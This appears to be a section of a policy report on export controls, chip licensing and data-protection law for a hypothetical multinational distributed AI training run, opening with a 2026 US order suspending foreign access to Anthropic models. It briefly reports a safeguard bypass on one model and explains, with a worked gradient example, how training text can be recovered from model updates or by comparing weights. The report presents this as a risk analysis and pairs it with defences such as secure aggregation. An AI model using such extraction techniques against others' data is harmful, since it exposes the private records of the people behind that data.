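On 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic by letter that it immediately needed a licence to let any foreign national use its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The requirement covered users abroad, foreigners in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic could not separate foreigners from Americans at such short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone.

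Fable is a version of Mythos with additional safeguards. Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, reports that Amazon said it had found a way around these safeguards that would give users Mythos's abilities to exploit software flaws. Anthropic replied that the flaws found this way were minor and that other public models could find them too.

The order was an "is informed" letter, in which BIS privately tells one company that it needs a licence to export something others may still export freely. BIS has often sent such letters about chips for China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told Congress in July that such letters do not need approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications.

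According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter cited as its legal grounds a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a regulation on exports that might end up with foreign military intelligence. The regulation concerns a few countries, such as China and Russia, but the letter covered every foreigner.

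Lawyers also doubted that using a model over the internet is an export. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had said that remote access to cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. A Fable user sends a question and receives an answer, but never sees the weights. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the government's likely reply that foreigners could train a rival model on Fable's answers, and compares this with compiled software. Someone can work out the source code from a compiled program with enough effort, but BIS does not treat giving that program to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

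These objections would protect a shared training run much less, because its sites exchange the weights themselves. According to the Harvard essay, access to weights is probably a release of technology. The operator could still argue, as Mayer Brown does about the letter, that the law defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use some other item, and that the government has not named that item.

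On 26 June a second letter allowed certain "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5 again. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) reports that Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days, including those on foreigners inside the United States. A customer with employees in Canada had sued on 23 June, arguing that the government had exceeded its powers, but the withdrawal may have left the court little to decide.

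Kessler told Congress that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not voluntarily share their models with the government before release (S&P Global, 2026). The administration reportedly completed a framework for such cooperation in August but did not publish it (Center for American Progress, 2026). Leicht argues that the June order was not aimed at American allies and that the administration did not seriously consider its effect on them. Governments in a shared run would have to expect that an order written for a domestic cybersecurity problem could stop A's updates on a Friday evening, even with no intention of harming the partners.

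### Chips for the foreign sites

The partners also need American licences to equip some of the sites. The November 2026 rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for companies headquartered in the United States. A site like Batam could use the exception if Oracle ran it, but a site owned by an Indonesian state company could not. For China, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case decisions for certain chips.

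The November rule also covers remote use of chips. A data centre anywhere in the world needs licensed chips if it provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) cites a TechCrunch calculation that the limit equals about 750 H100s. Country B's site has fifty times as many.

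Splitting the work does not avoid the limit, because BIS counts "linked data centers" together. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes these as facilities that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole, which fits a shared training run. Holland & Knight add that BIS also counts computing power supplied to a customer elsewhere who trains models for a Chinese company or provides models to one. If a Chinese company joined the five-country project, the chips at all the sites might need new licences, even those already in place. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a later change of use can trigger the requirement.

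The rule departs from BIS's earlier advice that a company providing computing power exports nothing, because it sends the user no goods, software or technology. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had also supported a bill in Congress to give it authority over remote access. BIS then issued the rule without waiting for the bill.

### Chinese, European and British export rules

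China keeps a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. In August 2020, while the US government was pressing ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business, China added personalised recommendation and several human-AI interaction technologies to the catalogue. ByteDance then needed a Chinese licence to include its recommendation algorithm in a sale. The catalogue as revised in July 2025 did not list language-model weights by name, though officials could try to apply one of its AI entries to them.

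Chinese officials have 30 working days to approve the export of a restricted technology in principle and, once the parties have a contract, another 15 to issue the licence. The two periods total nine weeks, almost two thirds of the length of the five-country run. China's Export Control Law of 2020 also covers technology that Chinese citizens or companies provide to foreigners, and lets the government impose temporary controls of up to two years on unlisted items.

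The EU's 2021 dual-use regulation covers goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses, including files sent electronically to recipients outside the EU. Its control list, as updated in late 2025, had no entry for model weights. Authorities can still require a licence for an unlisted item by telling the exporter that the item may be used for weapons of mass destruction or, in countries under an arms embargo, for a military purpose. A member state can also impose its own controls on unlisted items for reasons of public security. The Netherlands used this power in 2023 to restrict exports of chipmaking machines.

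Transfers between EU countries need no licence except for a short list of especially sensitive items. A run confined to the EU would therefore face few export controls, but if it included Britain, transfers between Britain and the EU would count as exports, since Britain has left the EU. British law is based on an earlier version of the EU regulation and also lets the government require a licence for unlisted items. Neither the EU's list nor Britain's applies to technology already in the public domain, which should exempt weights that the partners publish.

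### When a model contains personal data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts transfers of personal data to countries outside the European Economic Area. Transfers are simplest when the European Commission has issued an adequacy decision, which recognises another country's data protection as sufficient. Britain and Japan have one. The decision for the United States covers only companies that have joined the Data Privacy Framework. Exporters sending data to other recipients usually rely on standard contract clauses and must check whether the other country's surveillance laws would make those clauses ineffective. The EU's highest court annulled an earlier arrangement with the United States in 2020, with immediate effect.

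Remote access to data from another country can count as a transfer, even if nobody sends a file. Ireland's data-protection authority fined TikTok €530 million in May 2025, mainly because staff in China could view European users' data remotely. TikTok appealed. The same problem would arise if engineers in country E could read B's training text remotely.

It is less clear whether model weights count as personal data. In a December 2024 opinion, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, said that a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if the chance of extracting individuals' data from it, or of obtaining that data through ordinary questions, is insignificant. Authorities have to decide this model by model, considering all the means that anyone is reasonably likely to use. If the original processing was unlawful, they may order the developer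 to erase the model. A few months earlier, Hamburg's authority had argued that large language models do not store personal data because they hold only statistical relations between fragments of words.

A large model trained on the open internet would have difficulty passing the Board's test. In 2021, Carlini and colleagues got GPT-2 to repeat hundreds of passages from its training text, including names and telephone numbers. If a replica fails the test, every exchange of weights between B and a country outside the European Economic Area is a transfer of personal data. The opinion does not settle whether the updates exchanged during training also count.

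China requires a security assessment before an organisation exports personal information about more than a million people in a year, sensitive information about more than 10,000, or any "important data". Smaller exports may need only a standard contract or certification, and the smallest need neither. Foreign access to data stored in China counts as an export. Rules issued in March 2024 exempt personal data collected abroad and processed in China, if the processor adds no Chinese personal or important data. A Chinese site could therefore return its partners' text freely, but it might need an assessment to export a model trained on its own data. The assessment normally takes 45 working days after the authorities accept the application.

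In the United States, a Justice Department rule in force since April 2025 restricts bulk transfers of sensitive personal data to China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela, and to companies and people linked to them. The thresholds range from genomic data on more than 100 Americans to ordinary identifiers for more than 100,000. The rule applies even if the data is anonymised or encrypted. In one of the rule's examples, a company may not license a chatbot to its Chinese parent company because the chatbot can reproduce the health data it was trained on. By the same reasoning, a training project could not send a Chinese partner a model replica that can reproduce such data. The rule exempts official US government business, which might include a training project run by the government itself.

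### Training on data that stays at its site

DiLoCo allows each country to keep its training data at home. A site in Germany, for example, can train on German records and send only the model update abroad. Kryś and colleagues see this as an advantage for international projects, because no data has to move between jurisdictions. A model could also be trained on private records whose owners would never send them abroad.

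An update can still reveal some of the text behind it. For a layer that multiplies its inputs by a table of weights, the gradient is

G = δ₁·x₁ᵀ + δ₂·x₂ᵀ + … + δₙ·xₙᵀ

where xₜ is the layer's input for token t and δₜ is the gradient of its output. Suppose there is one token, with x = (2, 3) and δ = (1, −2). The rows of G are (2, 3) and (−4, −6), and both give away the proportions of x. An attacker can then look for the word that produces this input. With several tokens the rows are mixtures, but as long as there are fewer tokens than numbers in x, the attacker can still test which words fit. Petrov and colleagues used this in *DAGER* (2024) to recover whole batches of text exactly.

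The attack would fail against the five-country run. B processes about 12 million tokens in each step, far more than the 16,384 numbers in each x, so the mixtures fit every word equally well. Each update also combines 100 such steps.

But C could compare models instead. If it has the last merged weights θ and sees B's own update Δ_B, it can calculate B's replica as θ − Δ_B. It can then look for phrases to which B's replica assigns a much higher probability than the merged model does. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues (2020) found that comparing a language model before and after an update can reveal detailed information about the text used for the update. Rare passages that B's records repeat several times would be most at risk.

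The partners can hide the individual updates. B and C agree on a secret list of random numbers, which B adds to its update and C subtracts from its own. Each update then looks random, but the sum is unchanged. If every pair of countries shares such a secret, the synchroniser can recover only the total. If B drops out halfway, its secrets no longer cancel, so in the usual protocol the countries split their secrets among themselves in advance with Shamir's method, and the others can reconstruct what they need. Hiding the updates also makes it hard to tell which country sent a damaged one.

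The merged model can still memorise passages from its training data. Developers can reduce this by limiting how much any one document changes the weights and adding random noise, but doing so makes the model worse. VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter model that Google trained this way in 2025, performed about as well as ordinary models from five years earlier.

Dividing the layers among the countries protects the data less. In the pipeline described earlier, A needs all the text to start each batch, and E needs it to check the predictions. With Pluralis's compression, every country needs the tokens. Even without that compression, B might recover much of the text from the activations, because it can study the behaviour of the model that produces them. The partners therefore have to choose between keeping the text at home while the weights cross borders, which makes it easier to comply with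 data law, and keeping the weights at home while the text crosses, which makes it easier to comply with export controls and is also safer against seizure.

The difficulty is smaller inside the EU. The GDPR does not restrict transfers between member states, and a 2018 regulation forbids them from requiring non-personal data to stay within their borders, except on grounds of public security. In July 2026, Andersson Lipcsey and Negele nevertheless recommended that the EU clarify how its data-protection and sovereignty rules apply to training traffic between member states. They suggested doing this through the Cloud and AI Development Act, which was not yet law. The Commission had announced the Act in April 2025 as part of a plan to at least triple the EU's data-centre capacity in five to seven years.

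### The permissions the five countries would need

Suppose A is the United States, B Germany, C France, D Britain and E China. This group is unlikely, but it involves all of these laws. Each site has a replica of the model and keeps its own text, and the models may contain personal data.

| Exchange | Export permission | Data permission |
|---|---|---|
| A to B, C and D | none, unless BIS sends a letter | possibly a contract that bars passing bulk data on to China |
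| A to E | a licence if BIS sees a risk of military-intelligence use | forbidden if the model can reproduce bulk American data, unless exempt |
| B to C, and back | none as a rule | none |
| B and C to D | none as a rule | covered by Britain's adequacy decision |
| B and C to A | none as a rule | recipient in the Data Privacy Framework, or standard clauses |
| B and C to E | a licence if the authorities see a military use | standard clauses and a check of Chinese law |
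| D to the others | as for B and C | Britain's own version of the EU's transfer rules |
| E to the others | a licence if the catalogue covers the model | an assessment, contract or certification, depending on the data |

Foreign staff need separate permission. If BIS again controlled a model as it controlled Fable, a German engineer at A's site would need a licence to work on it, and a Chinese inspector who had come to verify a pause would need one too. A treaty that promises inspection would have to address this requirement.

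The other four could start the run without E, relying largely on contracts and existing decisions. If E joined, the partners would need new permission for many of the links, as well as chip licences for E's site and perhaps for the others.

### Withdrawal by letter

A government that can legally forbid a site from sending updates abroad has most of what it would gain by closing the site, with much less trouble. The government doesn't need police, a new law or the operator's passwords. The owner keeps the building and the chips, so the partners would find it hard to claim compensation for expropriation. The government can also aim the order at one partner and keep working with the rest.

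Suppose A's government issues an order on day 60 and lifts it after 18 days, as in Anthropic's case. A has half of the chips and the other four together have the rest, so each side does nine days' worth of the remaining work during the order. By then, each side's replicas have trained for about 311,000 steps without exchanging updates with the other side, whereas the first DiLoCo experiments tested at most 2,000 steps between exchanges. The partners would probably have to discard one side's work and would finish on day 109. If the model's layers were divided among the partners, with no copies abroad, the whole run would stop for the 18 days and finish on day 118.

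An export ban also stops updates from leaving country A but not from entering it. If A's partners kept sending updates while A sent none, A would benefit from all 300,000 chips and could finish on day 100, while its partners would need until day 140. The synchroniser should therefore stop sending anything to A as soon as A's updates stop. If the synchroniser is in A, the problem is worse, because the partners' updates flow into the country and the merged weights can't leave. The partners would want at least a standby synchroniser abroad and a rule that they switch to it immediately if a ban takes effect.

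A country that supplies the chips may also be able to restrict sites it does not host. A 2025 rule would have let the United States forbid one host country to send model weights to another if the first had trained them on American chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security has dropped that control but could write a similar one. The host country could disobey, since American officials have no authority over its police, but it would risk losing spare parts and future chips.

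The partners could ask each government to permit all the run's exchanges in advance and promise by treaty not to withdraw the permission. The United States, Britain and Australia have a comparable arrangement for military technology under AUKUS, their defence partnership. They announced AUKUS in September 2021, but the main American exemption from arms-export licences took effect only in September 2024, and some listed technologies still need a licence. Three years is a long time to prepare for a 100-day run, though the same permission could cover later runs. Governments would probably also insist on an exception for national security, the ground on which Lutnick acted in June 2026.
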